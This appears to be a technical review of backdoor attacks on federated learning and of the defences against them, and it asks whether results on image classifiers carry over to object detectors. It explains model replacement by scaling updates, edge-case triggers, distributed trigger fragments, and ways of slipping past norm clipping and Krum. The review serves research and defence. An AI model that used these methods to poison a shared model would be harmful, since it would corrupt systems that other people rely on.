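# Backdoor attacks on federated learning: trigger design, and whether it carries over from image classification to object detection

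## Federated training, backdoors and object detectors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many parties without pooling the data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. In a backdoor attack, a few malicious clients train their copies so that the shared model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker has chosen whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a white square in the corner of a photograph or a natural feature such as the colour of a car.

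Most experiments on these attacks use image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Vehicle cameras usually need object detectors, which find each object in a picture and mark its position. The two kinds of model differ in their outputs, training labels and evaluation metrics, so results on classifiers are by themselves only weak evidence about detectors.

### One round of federated training

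A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed doing most of this work on people's phones. The proposal was aimed at data such as photographs and typed text, which are private and bulky and can supply their own labels. For example, the next word a user types is the correct answer for a model that predicts the next word. The paper named the approach federated learning and called its rule for combining the phones' results Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still describes FedAvg as the most used such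 rule.

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish a "cross-device" setting, where the clients are up to billions of phones or sensors, from a "cross-silo" setting, where they are some 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals. They divide a round of training into five steps. The server picks some clients; a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi. These clients download the current weights and a training program. Each one trains on its own data. The server collects and combines the results, then applies the combination to the shared model. With phones, a typical round involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

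What the server combines are updates. A client's update is the difference between its weights after local training and the shared weights it received. With K clients in the round and a server rate η, the rule is:

new weights = old weights + η × (update₁ + update₂ + … + update_K) / K

If a weight starts at 0.50 and three clients return 0.56, 0.53 and 0.47, their updates are +0.06, +0.03 and −0.03, with a mean of +0.02. A server learning rate of 1 moves the weight to 0.52, the average of the returned values. *FDA-Opt* (2025) identifies plain FedAvg with this case. A rate of 0.1 moves the weight only to 0.502.

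The rule appears in several forms in the literature, and one has the wrong sign. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for federated backdoors, defines the update as local weights minus shared weights but puts a minus sign before the server rate. Taken literally, this would move the weight in the example to 0.48, away from what the clients have learned. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) and *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both use a plus sign. The error may come from a related convention, used in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020), that treats the negative of the average update as a stand-in for a gradient. Gradient descent subtracts gradients, so the two minus signs cancel in that case.

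Bagdasaryan and colleagues also divide by the total number of participants rather than the number selected for the round. With 100 participants and ten selected, their rate of 1 equals a rate of 0.1 in the rule above, so server rates from different papers have to be converted before they are compared. The original FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data, but Dao and colleagues weight all clients equally because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

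McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of separately trained networks produces a useful model. They trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using separate samples of 600 images each, and then averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, all clients, including malicious ones, start each round from the same shared model. A malicious client's update is then averaged with the others, which dilutes it. With ten clients, an attacker who shifts a weight by 0.10 moves the shared weight by 0.01, and the nine honest clients may move it in the opposite direction.

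The server can do little to catch such a client. The training images stay on the client's device, so the server can't check them for odd squares or wrong labels. It does receive the model updates, but these can also reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a simple text model can reveal exactly which words a user typed. For this reason, some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that the two obvious checks fail, because the server can't inspect the training data or, under secure aggregation, each client's update.

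That conclusion is right for systems with secure aggregation, where the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates. A defence that compares one client's update with another's cannot run on such a system. However, much of the research on defences assumes that the server has more information. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the server can inspect each client's update but has no clean data. Fenaux and colleagues also give the server a small clean dataset, between 1% and 4% of the total, on which it can retrain the model.

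Even a server that sees every update has trouble telling a malicious client from an unusual one, because honest clients hold different data. Avent and colleagues list the ways the data can differ. The inputs may differ, as when two people write the same word with different strokes. The mix of labels may differ, since kangaroos, for example, are found only in Australia and in zoos. Things with the same label may look different, as parked cars do in regions where snow covers them in winter. People may also label the same thing differently, and some clients have far more data than others. Experiments usually imitate only the uneven mix of labels, by splitting an ordinary dataset unevenly among simulated clients. The shares are often drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter α makes the split more uneven. All these differences make honest updates vary more, so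 a poisoned one is harder to detect, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues count uneven data among the conditions that make poisoning easier.

### Backdoors and their neighbours

Backdoor attacks began outside federated learning. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) traces them to BadNets, an attack on ordinary, centrally trained classifiers. The attacker stamps a small pattern on some of the training images, changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice, and leaves the rest unchanged. A network trained on this mixture learns the real task from the clean images and learns to associate the pattern with the chosen label from the stamped ones. The source class is the class the attacker wants the network to misclassify, and the target class is the one the attacker wants it to predict instead.

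Two goals together make this a backdoor. The model must behave normally on clean inputs, and it must give the chosen output on triggered ones. Fenaux and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a plain sum, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

loss on clean images with their true labels + loss on triggered images with the target label

The attacker needs the first term because nobody deploys a model that fails its ordinary tests. In federated learning, honest clients keep training after the attack stops, and each further round may weaken the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also want the backdoor to last for many rounds, a property usually called durability, which the sum does not include.

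Triggers are broadly either artificial or semantic. An attacker adds an artificial trigger to the image, such as a patch of pixels, while a semantic trigger is a feature already in the scene. Avent and colleagues illustrate both with an attacker who wants a classifier to label green cars as birds. With an artificial trigger, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and must add it again whenever he wants the error. With a semantic trigger, the green paint is enough, so any green car can activate the backdoor. A semantic trigger requires no tampering with the picture at test time, but it gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates.

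An untargeted attack aims to lower a model's accuracy in general, which anyone can detect by testing the model on labelled images. The same test is almost useless for detecting a backdoor, because the test images do not contain the trigger. Avent and colleagues observe that the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum. If the trigger happens to be a feature that every test image has, the backdoor shows up as a general collapse in accuracy. A backdoor therefore depends partly on its trigger being rare in normal use.

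Adversarial patches are easy to confuse with backdoors, because a photograph of a road sign with a patch on it may look just like one with a trigger on it. An adversarial patch is a pattern, often printed, that an attacker optimises against a finished model until the model misreads whatever carries it. The patch exploits the boundaries between classes left by normal training, so it needs no poisoned training, whereas a backdoor attacker moves those boundaries during training. One can tell them apart by testing the pattern on a model of the same kind that has had only clean training. An arbitrary trigger, such as a white square, should have almost no effect on that model, while a patch may well still have some effect. The test is less conclusive when the attacker has optimised the trigger too, since such a trigger may partly fool a clean model.

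A patch needs no access to training, but a backdoor has other advantages. Li and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker can pick the pattern in advance, whereas an adversarial attacker must work out the perturbation, typically by querying the model many times. The backdoor attacker can therefore choose a cheap, unremarkable pattern, and needs no access to the model once it is in use. For these reasons, Bagdasaryan and colleagues seem a little hasty in calling pixel-pattern backdoors strictly weaker than adversarial examples on the grounds that the attacker has to both poison the training and alter the input. They make an exception for semantic triggers.

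### Ways into the shared model

A malicious client can plant a backdoor through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training images or labels but leaves the training procedure alone. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or edits the update before sending it. Model poisoning can achieve everything data poisoning can, since poisoned data also produce a poisoned update. As Avent and colleagues remark, a defence that could stop arbitrary malicious updates would therefore stop data poisoning too, but a defence against data poisoning would not stop all malicious updates. Data poisoning is still worth studying because it requires less access. Someone who can influence what a device photographs, or how its owner labels the pictures, may have no access to its software. An attacker who controls the software can set the learning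 rate, train for longer, alter the finished weights and change tactics from round to round.

The difference between manipulating the model update and poisoning the training data also affects whether an attack carries over from classifiers to detectors. Averaging combines weights in the same way whatever the network computes, so an attack on the update may work on any network. Data poisoning depends on the labels, which for a detector include bounding boxes as well as classes.

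Attacks also differ in timing, with malicious clients acting in only one round in a single-shot attack and over many rounds in a multi-shot attack. Which is realistic depends on the setting. A phone in a fleet of hundreds of millions will probably take part in training once or never, while a hospital in a small consortium takes part in nearly every round. Many simulations fall in between. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, one malicious client takes part on average. However, about a third of the rounds have none, and honest training in those rounds works against the backdoor.

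Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack on a classifier. Clean accuracy (also "benign" or "main-task" accuracy) is the share of untriggered test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is "bird" and the model labels 870 of 1,000 triggered images as birds, the ASR is 87%. The triggered images should not include real birds. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a flawless model without a backdoor would have an ASR of 10% because it labels the real birds correctly. Neither number means much alone, since a model that labels every image "bird" has an ASR of 100%.

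### What a detector outputs, and how researchers score it

A classifier returns one label per image, while a detector returns a list whose length depends on the scene. Each entry has a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a box given by four numbers for its position and size. For a street scene, the list might hold a car at 0.94, a second car at 0.81 and a person at 0.67. The operator sets a confidence threshold and ignores the entries below it.

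The training data have the same form. Annotators draw a box around every object of interest and name its class, and these labelled boxes make up the image's annotation. During training, the software matches the detector's candidate boxes to the annotated ones and computes a loss with three parts. The location loss grows with the distance between a candidate box and the annotated box it should fit. The class loss penalises a wrong label, much as in a classifier. The object-presence loss, or objectness loss, pushes the confidence up where the annotation has an object and down where it has none, so the empty parts of an annotated image also train the detector to report no object there. (Some detectors fold this loss into the class loss by adding a "background" class.) An attacker can therefore poison detector data by relabelling a box, deleting it, or drawing one around nothing, whereas classifier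 data have only one label per image to change.

Researchers judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are aligned except that one is shifted sideways by 50 pixels, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels. Their IoU is therefore only 1/3, although half of each box overlaps the other. A common rule counts a detection as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, which for boxes of this size allows a sideways shift of at most about 33 pixels.

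Many detectors propose several boxes for one object, then use IoU to remove the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the most confident box, deletes the other boxes whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the most confident remaining box until it has processed them all. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS would keep both boxes in the example. If the shift had been 10 pixels, their IoU would have been about 0.82, and NMS would have kept only the more confident one. NMS usually compares only boxes of the same class, so a "car" box and a "person" box on the same spot do not remove each other.

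The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is average precision (AP), which researchers compute separately for each class. They rank all the predicted boxes of that class by confidence and go down the list. A box counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated object of the class is high enough and no earlier box has matched that object. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. Suppose there are four real cars and the detector returns five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. It finds the first two cars at a precision of 1 and the third at a precision of 3/4, and it misses the fourth. AP is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. The last wrong box doesn't lower AP, because it ranks below every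 correct one. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP, which some benchmarks also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

For a detector, mAP on clean images serves roughly the same purpose as clean accuracy for a classifier, but attack success rate has no obvious equivalent. A detector may draw a false "car" box around a triggered person and still keep the correct "person" box, since NMS removes neither. Whether the attack has succeeded then depends on whether the definition of success requires the correct box to disappear.

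## Model replacement: one client overwrites the shared model

Averaging dilutes a malicious client's update. In the first major attack on federated classifiers, Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this by having a malicious client train a backdoored copy of the shared model, then scale up its update so that the averaged model almost matched the backdoored copy. They called the method model replacement. In their experiments, it worked with one malicious client in a single round.

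"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tests model replacement on image classification and next-word prediction. The image task uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its 50,000 training images are split unevenly among 100 simulated clients, and the server draws ten clients per round. The word-prediction task uses Reddit posts from November 2017. Each of the 83,293 users counts as a client, and the server draws 100 per round.

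### Triggers already in the photographs

The attacker in the image task wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. CIFAR-10 already contained 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes, and 12 of cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Each feature served as a semantic trigger, so the attacker only had to change the label from "car" to "bird". In the word task, the trigger was the beginning of a sentence. After "pasta from Astoria is", for example, the model was to suggest "delicious".

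To control when the backdoor activates, an attacker can choose a feature that appears only when he introduces it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest a special hat or pair of glasses. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) develops this idea by editing sunglasses into pictures of people.

Although the striped wall isn't part of the car, it can influence a classifier's label for the whole picture. It is less clear that it would change the label a detector puts on the car's box.

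The malicious client trained on 640 ordinary images, as many as an honest client had, plus the trigger images. Each batch of 64 included 20 trigger images so that the model learned to tell green cars from other cars. The client also made six passes over its data, compared with two for honest clients, and used a lower learning rate.

Two choices in this design favour the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all the trigger images to the attacker, so no honest client trained on correctly labelled green cars. They say that the attack also works without this condition, but that the model then forgets the backdoor faster. They also tested each trigger on only three held-back pictures, from which they made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions. A success rate near 100% on variants of three photographs is rather weak evidence about green cars in general.

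### Why scaling defeats the average

Suppose the attacker wants the new shared weights to equal those of his backdoored copy, X. Putting X in place of the new weights in the averaging rule, and solving for the attacker's own update, gives:

attacker's update = (K / η) × (X − old weights) − (sum of the honest updates)

The attacker cannot see the honest updates, but late in training he can do without them. By then the shared model is near convergence, meaning that further training changes it little. It has already learned what the clients' data have in common, and each honest update mostly reflects peculiarities of one client's data. These updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so the last term is close to zero:

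attacker's update ≈ (K / η) × (X − old weights)

Suppose a round has ten clients and a server rate of 1, and one weight is 2.0 in the shared model and 2.6 in the attacker's copy. If the nine honest updates cancel and the attacker sends his true update of +0.6, the shared weight moves to 2.0 + 0.6/10 = 2.06. If he first multiplies the update by 10, he sends +6.0, and the shared weight moves to 2.0 + 6.0/10 = 2.6. This is equivalent to submitting a weight of 8.0. A model with such weights might perform badly, but the server only uses the average. The honest updates don't have to cancel exactly. If they added up to −1.0, the shared weight would still reach 2.5.

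Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in both tasks. In the image task, this is ten clients divided by a rate of 0.1, after converting their rate to the rule used here. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it from round to round until the backdoor works. In the word task, smaller factors also gave high success rates, and larger ones did not ruin the model.

The same scaling should overwrite a detector's weights, but it works best late in training. Early in training, honest clients are learning the same basic patterns, so their updates add up to a large change in the shared model that soon overwrites the backdoor. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 tended to last a long time.

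### One client, one round

In the single-shot attack, the backdoor's success rate rose to almost 100% as soon as the server averaged in the malicious update, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. A client that poisoned its data but did not scale its update failed to plant the backdoor. Over the next 95 rounds of honest training, the backdoor gradually weakened, faster for some triggers than for others. The striped wall worked better than the green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' images, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner.

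On CIFAR-10 the success rate also dropped soon after the attack, then partly recovered without further malicious updates. Their explanation is that an attacker using a low learning rate finds a backdoored model very close to the current shared model, in a region where most neighbouring models have no backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps and move the shared model away from that point, but it often drifts back to a version with the backdoor. A higher learning rate prevents the drop but makes the attacker's update larger and more conspicuous.

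With repeated attacks in the image task, an attacker who used model replacement and controlled 1% of the clients did as well as one who only poisoned data and controlled 20%. In the word task, 8 of roughly 80,000 clients were enough for an average success rate of 50%. The paper's introduction puts the number of clients data poisoning would need at 400, but its results section puts it at 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000. Either way, model replacement needs at least 50 times fewer clients.

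Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested an artificial trigger like the one in BadNets. Data poisoning alone left the success rate at 10%, the share of real birds in the test set. Model replacement planted this backdoor, but the attacker needed 20,000 clean images to stop his model from labelling most pictures as birds. That is 40% of the training set, far more than an ordinary client would hold. The semantic triggers needed only the usual 640 clean images.

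A scaled update is large, so a server that can see individual updates might simply reject it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose two ways round this. In "constrain-and-scale", the attacker adds a penalty for looking unusual to the loss that he minimises:

α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (anomaly loss)

The classification loss covers both clean and triggered inputs. The anomaly loss measures whatever the server checks, such as the distance from the shared model, and a smaller α puts more weight on avoiding detection. "Train-and-scale" is a simpler method in which the attacker trains without the anomaly loss, then enlarges the update only up to the size the server accepts. Several malicious clients can also split a large update among themselves.

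### Clipping the update

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, a reply by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), also uses a limit on update size as its main defence. The experiments used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, and treated each writer as a client. The server drew 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones, but did not need it to misread anyone else's. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted images, a condition that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had excluded from their main image test.

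The attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients. Sun and colleagues compared shares of 3.3% and 0.33%, which correspond to one attacker in every round and one in every ten rounds. They conclude that the attack weakens as the share falls below 1%. In a system with ten million phones, 1% would be 100,000 compromised phones.

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of writers whose sevens the attacker wanted the model to misread, from 10 to 50 (30 writers meant about 300 images). The backdoor was harder to plant with more writers. A network of fixed size then has to fit more exceptions without losing accuracy on the rest, and honest clients have more correct examples that work against the attack.

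Norm clipping limits how far any one client can move the model. The norm of an update is its overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a bound M, the server shortens any longer update to length M and leaves its direction unchanged:

clipped update = update × min(1, M / norm of the update)

With one weight, the norm is the size of the change. If the server in the earlier example clips at 1.0, the attacker's +6.0 becomes +1.0, and the shared weight moves to 2.0 + 1.0/10 = 2.1 instead of 2.6. Scaling still helps him, because his true update of 0.6 would pass unclipped and move the weight only to 2.06. If honest clients' updates didn't change the weight, he would reach 2.6 in six rounds. Clipping therefore forces the attacker to take part repeatedly, which gives honest clients time to pull the weight back.

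(Sun and colleagues' printed formula adds up the clipped updates without dividing by their number. Taken literally, it would move the weight to 3.0 in the example, so it is presumably a slip.)

Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the bound, M, and trains within it. He pulls his weights back whenever they move too far from the shared model, a technique called projected gradient descent. With 30 clients in a round, he has to keep his update within M/30 before scaling, or 0.1 for a bound of 3. The researchers found that a bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The small loss makes sense, since in most rounds 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 and would not have been clipped.

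A bound of 5 was too loose by itself, but also adding random noise to the weights helped. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method that clips updates and adds enough noise to hide any one participant's influence on the result. Sun and colleagues call their version "weak" because they added only enough noise to disturb the backdoor, much less than a useful privacy guarantee would need. The exact amount is unclear because their text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16, roughly six times the caption's figure.

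Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping and noise, but found that settings strict enough to stop the backdoor badly hurt the word predictor's accuracy. The two results don't really conflict, because the attacks differed. In the earlier test, up to 50 of the 1,000 clients in the attacked round were malicious, and together they planted a rare sentence. Sun and colleagues had one attacker among 30 clients, and the honest clients all had handwritten sevens in their own data. Clipping did little harm to accuracy in their test, but that may not hold for other tasks.

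Clipping is also difficult under secure aggregation, because the server cannot clip individual updates itself. Each client would have to clip its own update and prove cryptographically that it had done so. Sun and colleagues consider doing this efficiently an open research problem. Noise is less of a problem, because the server can add it after combining the updates.

### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, answered by changing what the attacker targets. Their "edge-case" backdoors use inputs that a good model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in the data. Every input x in the attacker's set must have a probability P(x) above zero and no higher than some small p. They exclude zero-probability inputs because those are easier to detect as foreign.

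For CIFAR-10, "Attack of the Tails" used 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, whose livery does not appear in the dataset, and labelled them "truck". Rotating the photographs gave 784 training and 196 test images. For digit classification, it used sevens from ARDIS, a collection of Swedish church records written by priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and labelled them "1". Similar attacks used photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume, tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and sentences about Athens.

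An edge case is still a semantic trigger. The green cars were rare only because Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept them away from honest clients, while Wang and colleagues looked for inputs that are naturally rare.

Rarity helps the attacker mainly because few honest clients train on the rare examples with correct labels. An honest client who has pictures of Southwest planes labelled "airplane" pushes the model back towards the right answer every time it trains. Without such pictures, honest training does not directly counter the backdoor, although it may still undo it by accident as it changes the weights for other purposes. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving some of the rare examples, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack was strongest when the attacker held all of the examples. It weakened but remained fairly strong when the attacker held half and about 2% of honest clients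 held the rest. It weakened further when the attacker held a tenth and about 5% of honest clients held the rest. The same pattern appeared in all five tasks.

Wang and colleagues' digit experiments are fairly comparable to Sun and colleagues'. Both teams used the same 3,383 EMNIST writers, drew 30 clients per round, tried to make the model read sevens as ones, and tested one attacker every ten rounds. At that frequency Sun and colleagues' attack was weak, while Wang and colleagues report that theirs worked even in its simplest form, in which the attacker only poisoned data. The comparison isn't exact because the networks and starting points differed, but the most obvious difference is that Wang and colleagues targeted nineteenth-century Swedish sevens, which hardly any honest client has, rather than the ordinary sevens that nearly all of them have.

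Rarity may also allow a smaller update, which matters when the server clips. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this that considers a change to one layer of a network. Let x be the numbers that reach the layer for a rare input, and x′ those for an ordinary input. The attacker wants a change Δ in the layer's weights that alters its output for x by some amount d and leaves its output for x′ alone. So Δx = d and Δx′ = 0, and subtracting gives Δ(x − x′) = d. It follows that:

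size of Δ ≥ (size of d) / (distance between x and x′)

If d has size 1 and the two inputs are 0.1 apart, the change must be at least 10. If the inputs are 2 apart, the change could be as small as 0.5, which would pass under a clipping bound of 2. The inequality only sets a minimum, and the theorem covers fully connected networks, whereas the image experiments used convolutional ones. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the result, not a proof of it.

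Wang and colleagues tested the attack against several defences, with one attacker every ten rounds:

| Defence | What the server does | Data poisoning alone, on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Shortens updates above a bound, here 2 | Gets through over many rounds |
| RFA | Replaces the average with a geometric median, which one extreme update affects less | Gets through over many rounds |
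| Krum | Keeps only the model closest to its nearest neighbours | Fails |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several models chosen in the same way | Fails |

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped data poisoning because training on the poisoned images produced an unusually large update. An attacker who also controlled the training procedure, and used projected gradient descent to keep the update small, evaded all four defenses. Krum even helped this attacker, because it selects one client's model as the next shared model. If it selects the malicious model, the attacker replaces the shared model without scaling the update.

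The evidence on noise is less clear. The paper's introduction lists defences based on differential privacy among those the attack withstands, but in its test on CIFAR-10, noise suppressed the backdoor. The noise also reduced overall accuracy, and accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell even more.

Defences that reject unusual updates have a similar side effect, because they can block a backdoor on rare inputs but also keep the model from learning about those inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes to ten honest clients, Krum never selected any of those clients' models. In another test, an honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum excluded both this client and the attacker, and the resulting model could not recognise the WOW planes.

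Wang and colleagues' results also help explain why data poisoning had looked so weak before. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed when the attacker's data contained too few edge-case images, and it was also weak when the data contained only edge cases. They recommend that more than half the data be edge cases, though their own digit attack mixed 66 old sevens with 100 ordinary digits, or about 40%. With a suitable mixture, they found that an attacker needed to control only 0.5% to 1% of all clients, which is one or two of the 200 clients in the CIFAR-10 task.

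Scaling now looks less essential than it did in 2018. *XMAM* (2022) describes groups of malicious clients that plant a backdoor together over several rounds without model replacement. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, judge that most defences work only against known attacks, and that an attacker who knows about them can get round them. The founding experiments are a poor basis for ranking attacks or defences, because they differ in data, networks, the share of attackers and, above all, whether honest clients hold the trigger images. For this reason, Dao and colleagues later retested attacks on classifiers under common conditions.

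## Triggers split among clients and triggers tuned during training

Scaling malicious updates can put a backdoor into the shared model in one round, but the backdoor fades as honest clients keep training. Later attacks changed the trigger to try to slow this fading. Some split the pattern into pieces and gave each malicious client a different piece. Others adjusted the pattern to suit the shared model as training went on. Many of these attacks also scale their updates, so their reported gains are in addition to the effect of model replacement.

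### One fragment per client

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack. The attacker splits one trigger pattern among malicious clients, for example by giving each of four clients one of four small rectangles near the image's top left corner. Each client adds its fragment to some of its training images and changes their labels to the target class. No client trains on the whole pattern, which appears only at test time.

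The shared model responded more strongly to the whole pattern than to any one of its four fragments. In one example, the poisoned model still classified a handwritten 4 correctly when any single fragment was present, but classified it as a 2, the target class, when all four were. A plausible reason is that the fragments' effects add up. Suppose the model's score for "4" is 3 points above its score for "2", and each fragment cuts that lead by 1. One fragment leaves "4" ahead by 2, while all four put "2" ahead by 1.

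Xie and colleagues tested DBA on three image datasets (MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet) and on a table of loan records, where the trigger was a set of values in chosen columns. The server selected ten clients per round. In the comparison attack, the attacker trained on the complete trigger, and the total number of altered pixels was within 4% of DBA's.

DBA had a higher success rate than the single shared trigger on all four datasets when the malicious clients took part in every round. In the single-shot test, the malicious clients scaled their updates by 100 and then stopped attacking. On MNIST, DBA's success rate was still 89% after 50 further rounds, compared with 21% for the single shared trigger.

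This comparison favours DBA in one respect, the number of scaled updates. "Single-shot" here means that each malicious client attacks in one round. On MNIST, the four DBA clients therefore sent four scaled updates, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the attacker with the complete pattern sent only one, in round 18. The two attacks altered similar numbers of pixels.

DBA's success also depended on when the four clients sent their scaled updates. If all four sent them in the same round, the combined change was so large that the model failed at its ordinary task. If they waited too long between attacks, the effect of the early fragments on the loan and MNIST models faded before the last one arrived. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, intervals of 1 to 50 rounds made little difference.

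Xie and colleagues then varied the size, spacing and position of the fragments. On MNIST, fragments one pixel wide rarely worked. Wider ones raised the success rate, both immediately and many rounds later, until it levelled off. Fragments in the four corners worked badly on all three image datasets. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, cannot connect fragments so far apart. Fragments that touched worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the backdoor faded sooner than with a small gap between them.

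Position had the largest effect. On MNIST, 40 rounds after the attack, the success rate was 91.57% for a pattern in the top left corner and 1.45% for one in the centre. (The text gives these as accuracies on the main task, but 1.45% is far below chance for ten digits, so they are presumably success rates.) The centre of a picture usually contains the object, so honest clients keep adjusting the weights that respond to those pixels. The loan data showed the same effect. After 20 rounds, a trigger in columns that mattered little for the prediction still worked 85.72% of the time, while one in important columns never worked. An attacker who wants a detector to misread one object among several has good reason to put the trigger on that object, but these results suggest that it would fade fastest there.

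DBA also did better than the shared trigger against RFA, which combines client updates using their geometric median, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, DBA's attack success rate had reached 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the shared trigger.

### Every combination of fragments

A model under DBA sees one fragment at a time in training but all of them at once in use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, narrowed this gap with the full combination backdoor attack, or FCBA. It trains the model on every combination of fragments except the complete pattern, and each combination has its own malicious client. A pattern with m fragments has 2^m possible selections, including the empty one and the complete one, so:

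number of malicious clients = 2^m − 2

With four fragments there are four singles, six pairs and four triples, which makes 14 clients.

The experiments used 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The trigger was a group of white blocks in the top left corner, covering about 2% of the picture. Liu and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 16 most common of the 43 classes in GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. For GTSRB they cite a benchmark for detecting signs in street scenes, but their task was classification, with one label for each picture of 32 × 32 pixels.

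Success rates 120 rounds after the attack were as follows:

| Dataset | FCBA | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 64.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.52% | 70.72% |
| GTSRB | 57.78% | 0.95% |

The gap on traffic signs is striking, but FCBA used 14 malicious clients (14% of all clients) over 14 rounds, while DBA used four (4%) over four rounds. Liu and colleagues matched only the amount of poison. On MNIST, for instance, each FCBA client poisoned 3 pictures per batch with two blocks on average, and each DBA client poisoned 21 with one block, so both attacks used 84 blocks (3 × 2 × 14 for FCBA and 21 × 1 × 4 for DBA).

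Another experiment in the paper helps separate these causes. Liu and colleagues ran DBA over 14 rounds, once with four clients and once with 14, using the same amount of poison. Spreading the poison over more rounds made the backdoor last longer, but also spreading it over more clients had no consistent effect. Part of FCBA's advantage therefore comes from attacking over a longer period, though its trigger combinations also helped. DBA's advantage over a single shared trigger may also come partly from a longer attack.

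Liu and colleagues conclude that existing defences struggle against FCBA, but in their own experiments a tighter limit on the norm of the updates weakened the backdoor with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. The attack also did much worse when the data were split very unevenly among clients (a Dirichlet α of 0.1), although clean accuracy also fell.

*SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) argues that FCBA suits only small federations. With a trigger of four fragments, FCBA needs 14 malicious clients, which make up 14% of a federation of 100 but only 3.5% of one with 400. The attack was less effective at the larger size in the paper's CIFAR-10 test. Adding fragments quickly raises the number of malicious clients needed. Nine fragments would require 2⁹ − 2 = 510, which is more than half of a federation of 1,000 and more than the whole of one with 400.

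The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that having few fragments weakens the attack. Feng and colleagues attribute the better results of patterns with more fragments to the larger number of malicious clients those patterns usually involve. Fourteen clients out of 400 might be too few whatever trigger they used. Isolating the effect of fragments would require varying their number while keeping the number of malicious clients fixed.

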